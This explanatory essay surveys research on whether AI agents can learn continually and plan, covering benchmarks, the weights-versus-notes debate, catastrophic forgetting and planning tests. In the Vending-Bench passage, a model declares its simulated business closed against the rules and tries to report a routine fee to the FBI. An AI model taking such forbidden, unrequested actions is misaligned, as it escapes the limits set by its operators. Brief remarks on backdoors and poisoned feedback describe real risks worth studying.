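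The gains also differed a lot by subject. Given its full history, Sonnet clearly improved in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in poker, the software project or the disease studies. In the disease studies, misleading correlations seem to have distracted the systems from the real pattern, which none of them found.

The order of the tasks also matters. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) expect a continual learner to reuse its experience without interference from experience that doesn't apply. *AgentCL* criticises earlier benchmarks for using series of tasks without much analysis of how the tasks relate. An agent that shows no gain on such a series may have failed to learn, or the tasks may have offered nothing to learn.

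The remedy is to control what each task can contribute to later ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, which uses controlled series of tasks in coding, web research and language reasoning to test memory and the ability to combine what an agent learned in separate tasks. Suppose the shop's agent learns in one job that the discount starts at exactly 100 euros, and in another that the database stores prices in cents. A third job, adding a discount to the database, needs both facts. If the agent does the third job better after the first two than without them, the improvement is called transfer, while a decline caused by doing ten unrelated jobs beforehand is called interference.

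*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) similarly arranges its five series of 100 tasks by difficulty and by how much an agent could reuse from earlier tasks. After each task, the agent gets feedback and can add to or revise a library of skills. *ContinualSkillBench* reports that working through the tasks in order generally helped, but that the gains varied substantially between models and subjects. The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested eleven leading model variants in four harnesses and still describes continual learning as a key challenge for agents.

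### Students and agents at the same games

Scores can't show which part of an agent's behaviour has changed. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) instead examines individual moves in three games where the move that attracts beginners is often bad. In Othello, played here on a six-by-six board, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. In Four in a Row, they extend the most visible line. In CircleCat, where the player places walls to trap a cat, they block the cell nearest the cat and leave other escape routes open.

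The researchers used a program to judge every legal move. One of their measures, greedy trap avoidance, covers only positions where the beginner's move is much worse than the best alternative. If a player faces ten such traps and chooses something better than the beginner's move in seven, the score is 0.7. The other measure covers all positions and also reflects how much better the player's move is:

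greedy value difference = average of P(player's move) − P(beginner's move)

P converts the program's ratings of the legal moves into positive shares that add up to 1, with better moves getting larger shares.

Thirty-two master's and doctoral students played 709 games, about 22 each. None reported recent experience with the game they played. The median student moved away from the beginner's strategy within the first ten games. The researchers also compared each student's first three games with a later set of three. In the later games, all 12 Four in a Row players chose the best move more often, and all nine CircleCat players were better at cutting off escape routes. If the changes were random, all 12 Four in a Row players would improve only about once in 4,000 times. The evidence from one Othello measure is weaker. Seven of 11 players got better at keeping more moves available than their opponent,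 but at least seven would improve by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Guo and colleagues then collected 128 games from each of four "self-evolving" agents, which are designed to improve from their own experience. One, CEL, writes down the rules it has inferred and a set of strategies. Another, ReasoningBank, turns past successes and failures into reusable advice. The agents sometimes improved for a while, but the gains were noisy and often disappeared in later games. The agents had far more practice than the students, so a lack of practice can't explain the difference.

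Guo and colleagues describe agents that had learned the vocabulary of strategy better than how to apply it. The agents' reflections often sounded sensible, but an agent would store advice such as "preserve mobility" or "cut off the shortest path" and then fail to check its moves against that advice.

Some failures had little to do with learning. In Four in a Row, an agent might correctly identify a line it had to block, then miscalculate where its piece would land. A few lines of code would fix that, though better notes wouldn't. Fox and colleagues' agent, described in the previous section, could write its own code.

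The study has no comparison run without experience, so it measures how performance changes over time rather than how much experience improves it. This matters less here than in most tests because the games don't get easier. A larger limitation is that the researchers identified the causes of failure by reading selected records of play, so we don't know how common each cause is.

### Where a lesson gets lost

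Suppose an agent playing Earthborne Rangers needs to learn to deal with threats before pursuing objectives. That lesson can fail to change its play in at least four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't write the lesson down | It records its score, but not that fatigue ended the day early | Give it good notes |
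| The lesson is too specific | "Avoid the creature by the bridge on day 2" | Change the details of the next task |
| The agent doesn't find the lesson | The advice is in a file it never opens | Put the advice in the prompt |
| The agent has the lesson but doesn't follow it | It reads the advice, then runs past a threat | Compare its moves with the advice in front of it |

Epoch AI ran something close to the first test in July, when it gave models all the advice that an experienced player could think of. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives and remained well below the expert's score of 20, so most of their shortfall came from something other than missing notes. A later guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, helped more. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that agents have trouble turning general advice into specific moves, though the later guide also contained more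 information.

Continual Learning Bench helps separate the losses from taking notes from other problems. An agent with the full history doesn't have to decide what to write down. Replacing that history with a notepad reduced GPT-5.4's gain by about 12 points and Sonnet's by about seven, so choosing what to keep causes losses. But even with the full history in the context window, the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Some of the remaining improvement is impossible for any learner, because it has to discover the hidden structure before using it.

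It is harder to tell whether the agent never found a lesson or ignored it. The full history puts every earlier task in the context window, but models can miss facts there, as the long-context tests showed. Researchers would need to record which notes the agent read before each decision and check whether the decision followed them. Guo and colleagues' records show that agents sometimes ignore advice they have stored, but not how often.

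EBR-bench can't reliably detect lessons that are too specific, because the model plays the same part of the campaign every time. A note about where one mission starts is useful on all ten plays but might be worthless in the next part of the campaign. Series of related but different tasks, like those in AgentCL, are better suited to detecting such lessons.

### From ten plays to months of work

An experienced person needs 20 to 40 hours, or about a week of work at most, to play the EBR-bench segment ten times. The recent gains show that models can improve at least somewhat with practice, but they are much weaker evidence about whether models would improve during a job that lasts for months.

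Practice in the game is unusually well organised. The rules and available objectives are the same on every play, and each play ends before the next begins. In a job, a lesson from March may not apply again until August. By then the product or the customer may have changed, and the agent has many more notes to search and correct. In Uddin and colleagues' tests, described earlier, memory systems already did worse over a simulated quarter than over a week.

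We also can't assume that 100 plays would bring ten times the gain of ten. People often improve quickly at first and then slow down, and a model might stop improving once it had found the obvious lessons. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 plays during the summer but dropped them in September because the extra plays had little effect. Those runs used models that had gained less from the first ten plays than Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 did, so they don't show where the newer models would level off.

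Continual Learning Bench has more variety, but its series contain only tens of tasks. Such short series favour keeping the full history, the method that did best on the benchmark, because this is easy for 40 database questions and much harder for a year of work. A fair test of improvement over months of work would have to run until the history no longer fits in the context window. It would also need a second agent to do the same late tasks without the earlier experience.

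## Whether lasting learning requires changing the weights

Some researchers think they already know how a months-long test would turn out. In their view, an agent can't build up months of skill while its weights stay the same, however good its notes are. The argument has three premises:

1. The skill that a worker gains over months is too large, or too hard to put into words, to fit in notes.
2. Only a model's weights can hold skill of that kind.
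3. The weights of a deployed model don't change.

If all three are true, no deployed model can acquire such skill.

### The saxophone students

The best-known version of this argument comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. However much the teacher improves the instructions, no student will play well.

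Patel spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools from language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, and they did not improve, while his human editors kept improving by noticing small things about what the audience liked. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

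Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that people don't start out able to do every job; they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn programming or medicine. This is a reason to want AI that learns on the job, but it doesn't show whether the learning has to be stored in the weights.

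Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is stricter. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that learning has to happen during an agent's normal interaction with the world, and that language models make no changes when something unexpected happens. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices that its approach is wrong and starts again, but Sutton wasn't persuaded. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he answered "Their weights never change" when an interviewer brought up the memories that assistants keep about their users.

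GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games showed that Sutton's claim is now hard to defend as a description of behaviour. It makes more sense as a claim about what lasts, since Astra's discoveries about one game did not change the model.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

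Suppose an agent has a single weight, which is also its prediction. In one place the right answer is 1, and in another it is −1. The best fixed weight is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 at every step. A second agent always predicts the last answer it saw. Its squared error is 4 on the first step after each move and 0 after that, so if it spends 100 steps in each place, its average error is only 0.04. (If it moved at every step, the average would be 4, and it would do better to stay at 0.)

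The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) summarises a talk in which Javed argued that algorithms that work well for models with spare capacity can fail when the world is too big for the model. He recommended algorithms that learn continually and use little compute.

The hypothesis gives a good reason for an agent to keep changing, but the change needn't be in its weights. If the agent could read a note of which of the two places it was in, and had been trained to use such notes, one fixed set of weights would give the right answer every time.

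Javed accepts that new text can change what a model does, but only in ways the model has already learned. He compares the missing ability to that of people who relearn to walk after losing the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet. A written explanation wouldn't be enough.

### Amodei's reply and Douglas's forecast

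Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks models can learn most of what a job requires without continual learning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he argued that a model starts with far broader knowledge than any new employee and picks up much of the rest from its context window. He said learning from context is a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job, but that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. For example, a model can read a large body of code that a programmer might need six months to understand.

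Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code itself serves as a written memory of the work. Amodei took this as support for his position, since it meant reading was enough. Both have a point, because reading works where people have written down what matters, which programmers have to do and many other workers don't.

Amodei also expected continual learning to be solved fairly soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, quotes him as saying in summer 2025 that it was probably "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

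With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong if read strictly. In August 2026, Patel still wrote about continual learning as something in the future, and in October the *Continual Learning Exam* benchmark still described it as a key challenge. Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying, though, and the newest models' improvement with practice at Earthborne Rangers is some progress. In February, Amodei estimated that there was a good chance of a solution within a year or two, and that period hasn't ended yet.

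Patel's forecast for 2026, in a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, was more cautious. He expected companies to release something that they would call continual learning and that would be real progress, but he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes Interconnects, doubts that human learning is the right target and objects to trying to make language models more like people. Lambert expects larger systems with more context to end up doing something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

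### What text can carry

The first premise makes two claims, and the one about size is the weaker. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read the 750,000 words in a million tokens. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which at the same speed comes to 20 million tokens. This counts only words, and an editor also learns from sights and sounds. In the illustrative model from the section on memory, a window of 20 million tokens would need about 6.6 terabytes of cache, so Amodei may be right that longer contexts are an engineering problem, but it is a large one. But an agent doesn't need to hold everything in its window. The best system in *LongMemEval-V2* did fairly well at searching records several times that long.

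The claim about tacit skill, skill that people can't put into words, is stronger, but one of Patel's own examples counts against it. When he wrote an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote one and showed the model the result, and its next suggestions were good. The rewritten paragraph was enough, without any description of Patel's taste. A harness could save that paragraph, along with a hundred others, and show them to the model the next day. Notes can contain examples as well as instructions, and models learn well from examples even in very long inputs, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the *ATLAS* tests.

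Patel also complained that Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because compaction had dropped the reason for it. Keeping the original record would fix that without changing the weights.

The student in the saxophone story also starts with less than a model does. She can't play at all, while a model that starts work as an editor has read a great deal of edited prose. A closer comparison is an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and gets a page of notes about tempos and solos. The notes can be very useful, but they won't replace a few months of playing together.

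The original account fits better when training never supplied the skill. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. No person knows how to fly that way, so no one can write the instructions, and the drone would have to learn from its own flights.

There is also some evidence that text is not enough in more ordinary tasks. Agents struggled with the recurring pitfalls in *LongMemEval-V2* even when they had the right records, and general advice from an experienced player helped models only a little in Earthborne Rangers.

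The first premise is true of some skills and false of many others, and nobody has measured how much of an ordinary job depends on each kind. The second premise is too strong, because examples in a context window can convey some of what people can't describe, and programs that an agent writes for itself can capture more. Weights still have an advantage for anything the agent needs all the time, because the model doesn't have to search for what is in its weights or use tokens to read it.

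The third premise describes what companies usually do, but there are exceptions. The software company Cursor uses data from its users to update the weights of Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Javed believes Cursor does the same with its Composer model. He counts both as continual learning, but inefficient, because the company pools data from thousands of people before each update. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

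### Forgetting with two weights

The obvious alternative is to adjust the weights after each conversation, but doing so damages what the model already knows. A model with two weights is enough to see why. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0.5, so the model correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 1). Now it has to learn to give 0 for (1, 0), where it currently gives 0.5.

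Suppose we train the model only on the new example. Because x₂ is 0, the second weight has no effect on the answer, so training doesn't change it. The first weight falls to 0. The model now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would answer both questions correctly, but training on the new example alone doesn't reach them because it never changes the second weight.

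Each of a large model's billions of weights helps with many different things, so training the model on one new subject can worsen its answers on others. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes it as one side of a dilemma known since the 1980s, which is that a system must change to learn but forgets if it changes too easily.

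Researchers disagree about whether larger language models forget more or less. Transformer mentions some evidence that they forget more, while Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), cite work in which they forgot less. There had also been little theoretical understanding of when and why continual learning fails, so Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2026), proposed a theory of it for deep, wide networks.

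### Ways to protect old knowledge

**Replaying old data** is the simplest remedy. If we train the small model on both examples together, it reaches (0, 1) and answers both correctly. With a large model, developers mix older material into the new training data. They have to keep that material and pay to train on it again, and a company that adapts someone else's model may never have had it. Some methods have the model generate imitation examples of its earlier tasks instead.

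**Penalising changes to important weights** avoids storing the data. The standard method is elastic weight consolidation, which replaces the usual training loss with

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. λ sets how much the old task matters. Changing an important weight adds a larger penalty, so training tends to change the others.

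In the small model, both weights matter equally to the old answer, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. If L_new is half the squared error, training has to minimise

½w₁² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 0.5)² + (λ/2)(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at w₁ = λ / (2(1 + λ)) and w₂ = 0.5. With λ = 1, the first weight ends at 0.25, and both answers are wrong by 0.25. A larger λ reduces the error in the old answer and increases the error in the new one, and the two errors always add up to 0.5. The method never reaches (0, 1) because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, even though lowering w₁ would do no harm if w₂ rose by the same amount.

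Changing only a small part of the model preserves most of its old knowledge. Suppose the small model had a third input that is 1 for the new question and 0 for the old one. Training could set the third weight to −0.5 without changing the other two, and the model would answer both questions correctly.

| Training | Weights | Old answer (should be 1) | New answer (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
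| New example only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both examples | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty, λ = 9 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Third weight only | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 |

Real networks seldom have a spare weight that responds only to the new task, so the methods have to create one or find one. Some methods that Bell and colleagues survey add a new subnetwork for each task, while others reserve a sparse set of existing weights. The most popular version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes a large table of weights W and adds the product of two much smaller tables, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the addition has about 262,000 weights, or 0.4 percent of the number in W. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which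 works for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an absurd number of notes.

**Training during use** lets a model adjust some of its weights while it reads. Google's Titans design puts a small memory network beside a frozen main model, and the small network updates its weights when the input is surprising. Bell and colleagues warn that training during use takes extra computation after deployment, may miss a user's long-term preferences, and can itself cause forgetting if it disturbs what the model learned earlier.

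**Continual backpropagation**, from Sutton's group, addresses the opposite side of the dilemma. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, starts from random weights. Training gradually reduces their variety, which makes it harder for the network to learn anything new. Continual backpropagation keeps adding units with fresh random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful. To prevent forgetting, Sutton would combine it with a separate, learned learning rate for each weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives.

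Sutton says that the right algorithm makes forgetting "totally curable", but that remains to be shown for large models. Javed says that the method wouldn't work on an existing model, because a network has to learn its learning speeds along with everything else, so someone would have to train a new foundation model from scratch. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and gives this as one reason the big companies haven't tried.

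### Results so far

Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, attracted the most attention of any result in this period. In its design, some layers of the network change quickly in response to new information, and others change slowly to preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. Its versions had from 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, while outside estimates put Gemini 3 Pro at about a trillion.

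Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The benchmarks didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings, as Patel wants an editor to do. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the method was enough by itself.

Other groups are working on what a model should learn. *What AI Still Doesn't Know* (Young, 2026) describes a system from Richard Zemel's team at Columbia University that uses written instructions to control what goes into the model's memory. A hospital could use it to handle patient records more selectively. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram argue that models are already clever enough for most purposes and mainly need to absorb new situations. They want to do this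 by training the weights.

None of this comes close to a model that could work in an office for six months and gain the skill that much experience should bring. Cursor's updates are the nearest thing in wide use, and they work partly because they use large batches of data from many users, which are much less likely to damage a model than a stream of examples from one person.

### One model for every user

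Even if the problem of forgetting were completely solved, companies would have practical reasons not to change the weights. The first is the cost of storage. The example model in the section on memory needs 140 gigabytes for its weights, so separate copies for a million users would take up 140 petabytes.

Running the copies would be an even bigger problem. A chip must read the weights from memory each time it produces the next token, and when thousands of conversations share the same weights, one read serves them all. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when producing more than 2,400 sequences at once. A person with a private set of weights might use over 100 times as much computing power per token. A large company with enough traffic could avoid most of that extra computation.

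LoRA avoids much of this because users can share the main weights and each keep only a small addition, which would take up about half a gigabyte in the example above. But an addition works only with the model it was trained on. When the company releases a new model a few months later, it has to train each user's addition again, whereas a file of notes works with the new model straight away.

Privacy is a reason to keep each user's data separate, which makes it harder to pool what a model learns from different users. Someone can delete a note that contains a client's name, but if training has spread the name across millions of weights, nobody knows which ones to change. Patel expects AI companies to push for access anyway, by giving discounts to customers who let the model train on their work or withholding the best models from those who refuse.

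Some of the experience a model learns from will also be malicious. Transformer points out that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist. Patel worries about backdoors, which are planted behaviours that stay hidden until a certain signal appears. A false note can also do harm, as the tests of saved preferences showed, but a person can read and remove it.

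Changing the weights after release could also undermine safety testing, because companies now test a model before release and assume that the same weights will be running afterwards. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning, the earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, makes the same point about alignment, since many methods for making models behave well assume a single model that doesn't change. Patel suggests replacing the one inspection before release with monthly or quarterly ones. A company that updates in batches, as Cursor does, could test each version before users get it, but a company with a million private models that change every day could test only a sample.

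An agent that updates itself also needs a way to choose which experiences to learn from. Liu says that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data and work out what problem it is trying to solve, while current methods depend on people to prepare the data. Patel's editors can see that a clip did well and think about why. An agent that trained on every popular clip might learn that the editing was good when the clip was popular because the guest was famous.

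## Planning when results come late or success is a matter of judgment

Patel's editors find out within days how a clip has done, but a wedding planner has to wait until the wedding day. The venue, catering and flowers also come out of one budget, so saving money on the venue doesn't help if the flowers then cost too much. Afterwards, the two families may disagree about whether the wedding was a good one.

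Planning the wedding involves three difficulties that a puzzle like Blocksworld doesn't: a constraint that applies to the whole plan, consequences that appear much later, and a goal with no agreed test of success.

### Four reasons for a bad result

An agent may do badly at work like this because it lacks knowledge, context or taste, though people tend to conclude that it can't plan. Knowledge means facts about the world, such as the fact that hotels in the city double their prices during a trade fair. Context means facts about this particular job that the employer knows and never wrote down. Taste is the ability to tell which of two acceptable results is better when no rule decides. It is a planning failure if the agent had the facts and knew what counted as good, but still chose a course of action that couldn't produce a good result.

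To tell these apart, an evaluator can supply what might be missing and run the task again. If an agent still overspends on hotels when it has the price list, missing price information didn't cause the overspending. Few evaluations do this, so most of the diagnoses below are judgments about what information the agent had when it went wrong.

### Budgets, broken tools and circular routes

The benchmark DeepPlanning tests the first difficulty with travel and shopping tasks that have to stay within a budget. This is harder than making each purchase sensibly. In an invented example, a traveller has 300 euros, and the only suitable hotel costs 150. The cheapest flight costs 90 euros but lands after the last bus, so the traveller needs a 70-euro taxi and goes 10 euros over budget. A 130-euro flight arrives in time for a 5-euro bus, which brings the total to 285 euros.

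An agent that takes the cheapest flight spends 160 euros on getting there and can't afford the hotel. With the more expensive flight, it spends 135 euros on getting there and has 15 left after paying for the hotel. No single booking exceeds the budget, and the problem appears only at the last one, when fixing it means changing the first. The greedy agents in Wang and colleagues' graph experiments made the same mistake. But if the agent never saw the bus timetable, it chose reasonably from what it knew, and its mistake was not looking up more before choosing.

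Plans also fail when something they depend on stops working. PlanBench-XL, from June 2026, gives agents access to 1,665 tools, some of which fail. Finding the right tool is already hard at that scale, since at 100 tokens each, the tool descriptions would fill a sixth of a million-token context window. When a tool fails, the agent has to find another way to the same result. Continuing to call the broken tool is bad planning if the agent knows of a substitute, but otherwise the problem is a lack of knowledge.

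Models also had trouble replanning in LLM-WikiRace, where a player starts at one Wikipedia article and has to reach another by following links. In February 2026, the best model won 23 percent of the hard games. Models often looped after a failed attempt. Knowing what an article is likely to link to helps a player choose where to go, but a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the loops. An agent that returns to the same article for the third time has already seen where its links lead, unless the harness has dropped the earlier steps from its context window.

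A harness could stop most loops by keeping a list of visited articles. The February score is also a poor guide to how well December's models plan. On ARC-AGI-3, whose games also penalize going in circles, scores rose steeply between March and September.

### A vending machine that wouldn't close

Two benchmarks test late consequences by having an agent run a simulated business. In YC-Bench it is a start-up, and in Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, it is a vending machine. The vending machine needs nothing clever. The agent orders stock, fills the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of two dollars a day. One run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless went badly wrong:

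1. The model ordered goods and received an expected delivery date.
2. When that date came, it assumed that the goods had arrived, though they hadn't, and gave instructions to restock the machine.
3. The restocking failed because there was nothing to put in.
4. The model concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed, which the simulation doesn't allow.
5. The daily fee kept leaving the account. The model took this for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

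The original plan was fine, but the model mistook a prediction for something it had observed and then explained each new surprise on that basis. Checking the stock at any point before step 4 would have corrected the mistake. The Vending-Bench paper found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so forgetting is an unlikely cause.

The simulated business runs for months, but this mistake caused its damage within a day. A bad result on a long task can come from an ordinary slip like this, so it is weak evidence that an agent can't weigh distant consequences. The run is also weak evidence about current agents because the model dates from 2024.

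### Slay the Spire at two difficulties

Slay the Spire is a better test of late consequences, because the player makes many small choices whose value becomes clear only near the end. The player climbs a tower, fighting enemies with a deck of cards and adding cards along the way. The run ends if the player's health reaches zero. A card that helps in the first few fights may be useless against the last enemy, and by then the player can't go back for a better one.

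Epoch AI uses the game and its sequel in a benchmark called SpireClimb. The agent has to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier, but now win over 90 percent of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give more of the October results:

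| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, base difficulty | 98% | Not given | Not given |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | Not given | About 95% |

The other models tested won almost none of their runs at the original's hardest difficulty.

In the first two rows, Astra reads the same screen and clicks the same buttons at both difficulties. It wins 98 percent of easy runs, so an inability to operate the game doesn't explain its losses on hard ones. The hardest setting leaves less room for choices that are merely reasonable.

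Missing knowledge probably explains little, if any, of the shortfall. Models know a lot about the original game, which came out nearly a decade ago. They know less about the sequel, which came out in 2026, yet Astra won it more often. The two win rates aren't directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but a model that depended on remembered advice should have done badly in the new game.

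Excessive caution is a more likely cause. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, describes research in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty. They struggled in the later part of the game and died from playing too safely. The dangerous optional fights give the best rewards, so a player who avoids them stays healthy for a while but then meets the strongest enemies with a weak deck. If this is what happened, the models were planning, but not far enough ahead.

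A specialised program shows that the distant consequences can be learned. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that won 90 of 100 games at the top difficulty, playing one character, the Ironclad. It began with almost no knowledge of the rules and trained in the style of AlphaZero on a desktop computer for about a month, playing about 13.8 million games. In the test it examined up to 262,000 positions per move, without access to the outcomes of the game's random events in advance. It got its information from the game's software, while the models in SpireClimb had to use the screen.

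With enough games behind it, such an engine can estimate the chance of winning from the current position. A choice with a late consequence then gets a good or bad score straight away. Without that many games, the effect of one choice is very hard to see. Suppose that taking a certain card early on raises the chance of winning from p₁ = 17 percent to p₂ = 20 percent. For the difference to stand out from luck by about two standard errors, the number of runs needed with each choice is

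n ≈ 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 1,340. (Epoch AI would need as many runs of each model to be confident that Sol really plays better than Astra at the hardest setting.) Amber Eye could learn from differences this small. A company that launches one product a year can't, and neither can an agent working for it. They have to reason about what the launch will do, with little help from the results of earlier ones.

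### Evaluations that METR's staff couldn't use

It is clear when a run of Slay the Spire has been lost, but for some of the most important research work, experts have to read the result and judge whether it is good. METR added judgment tasks of this kind in November 2026.

In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

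Missing context may have been part of the trouble. METR's staff know which evaluations they have already tried, which ones were easy to cheat on, and which questions they need answered. A newly hired researcher wouldn't know these things either, and might also produce a competent design that nobody needed. METR could test this by giving a model its records of abandoned evaluations and asking for new designs. If those were still no use, a lack of taste would be the better explanation.

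In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Poor planning can hardly explain this, since the task doesn't require a series of actions. The task also needs little private context, because the whole argument is in the text. Otherwise it requires only knowledge of philosophy, which these models have in abundance, and judgment about how much an objection damages a position. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated, which is probably the same test.

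In such a test, human raters' judgments count as the right answers. That gives people an advantage if they share the raters' assumptions, though it is hard to see what else could serve as a standard. It also makes progress slow to measure. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The models kept improving on checkable work over the same months. In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before publication.

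### Good experiments on other people's questions

Researchers use "taste" for several abilities, and models are much better at some than at others. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but tests only the last two. Each of the eight tasks gives the model a fixed research problem of the kind found in frontier AI development. The model decides which experiments to run, a separate coding agent runs them and reports back, and the model chooses the next one. The coding agent is the same for every model, so the models' programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

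Sherburn measures taste by how little computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours on a chip and a model reaches it after ten, the model has twice the taste. The human standard was the best expert attempt at each task, drawn from 24 experts with at least two per task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 20 models released since 2023, with 2.3 times the experts' taste at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the experts at this, but how much better is uncertain.

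The best models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved, but it doubles every 14.6 months when measured by the final score they reach, with no recent acceleration.

So models aren't generally bad at judgment. But in *TasteVal*, someone else has chosen the problem, and the model can use each experiment's result while it is still working. A model that has to judge the problem itself doesn't have this help.

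*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgment with pairs of proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Other human researchers would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time and guessing would give 50. With 92 pairs, chance could shift the model's result by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than people and may have been hardly better than guessing.

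The same split appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the fields' broad direction but fell well short of matching their concrete approaches. This measures whether a model would do what people did, which isn't quite the same as having good taste, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. Still, it seems unlikely that most of the unmatched proposals were excellent.

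An agent that chooses its question badly may carry out an excellent plan for something not worth doing, and better search or a longer memory wouldn't help. Gowers's "nose" for whether a proof is getting anywhere is a related ability, but it concerns progress on a question that someone has already chosen.

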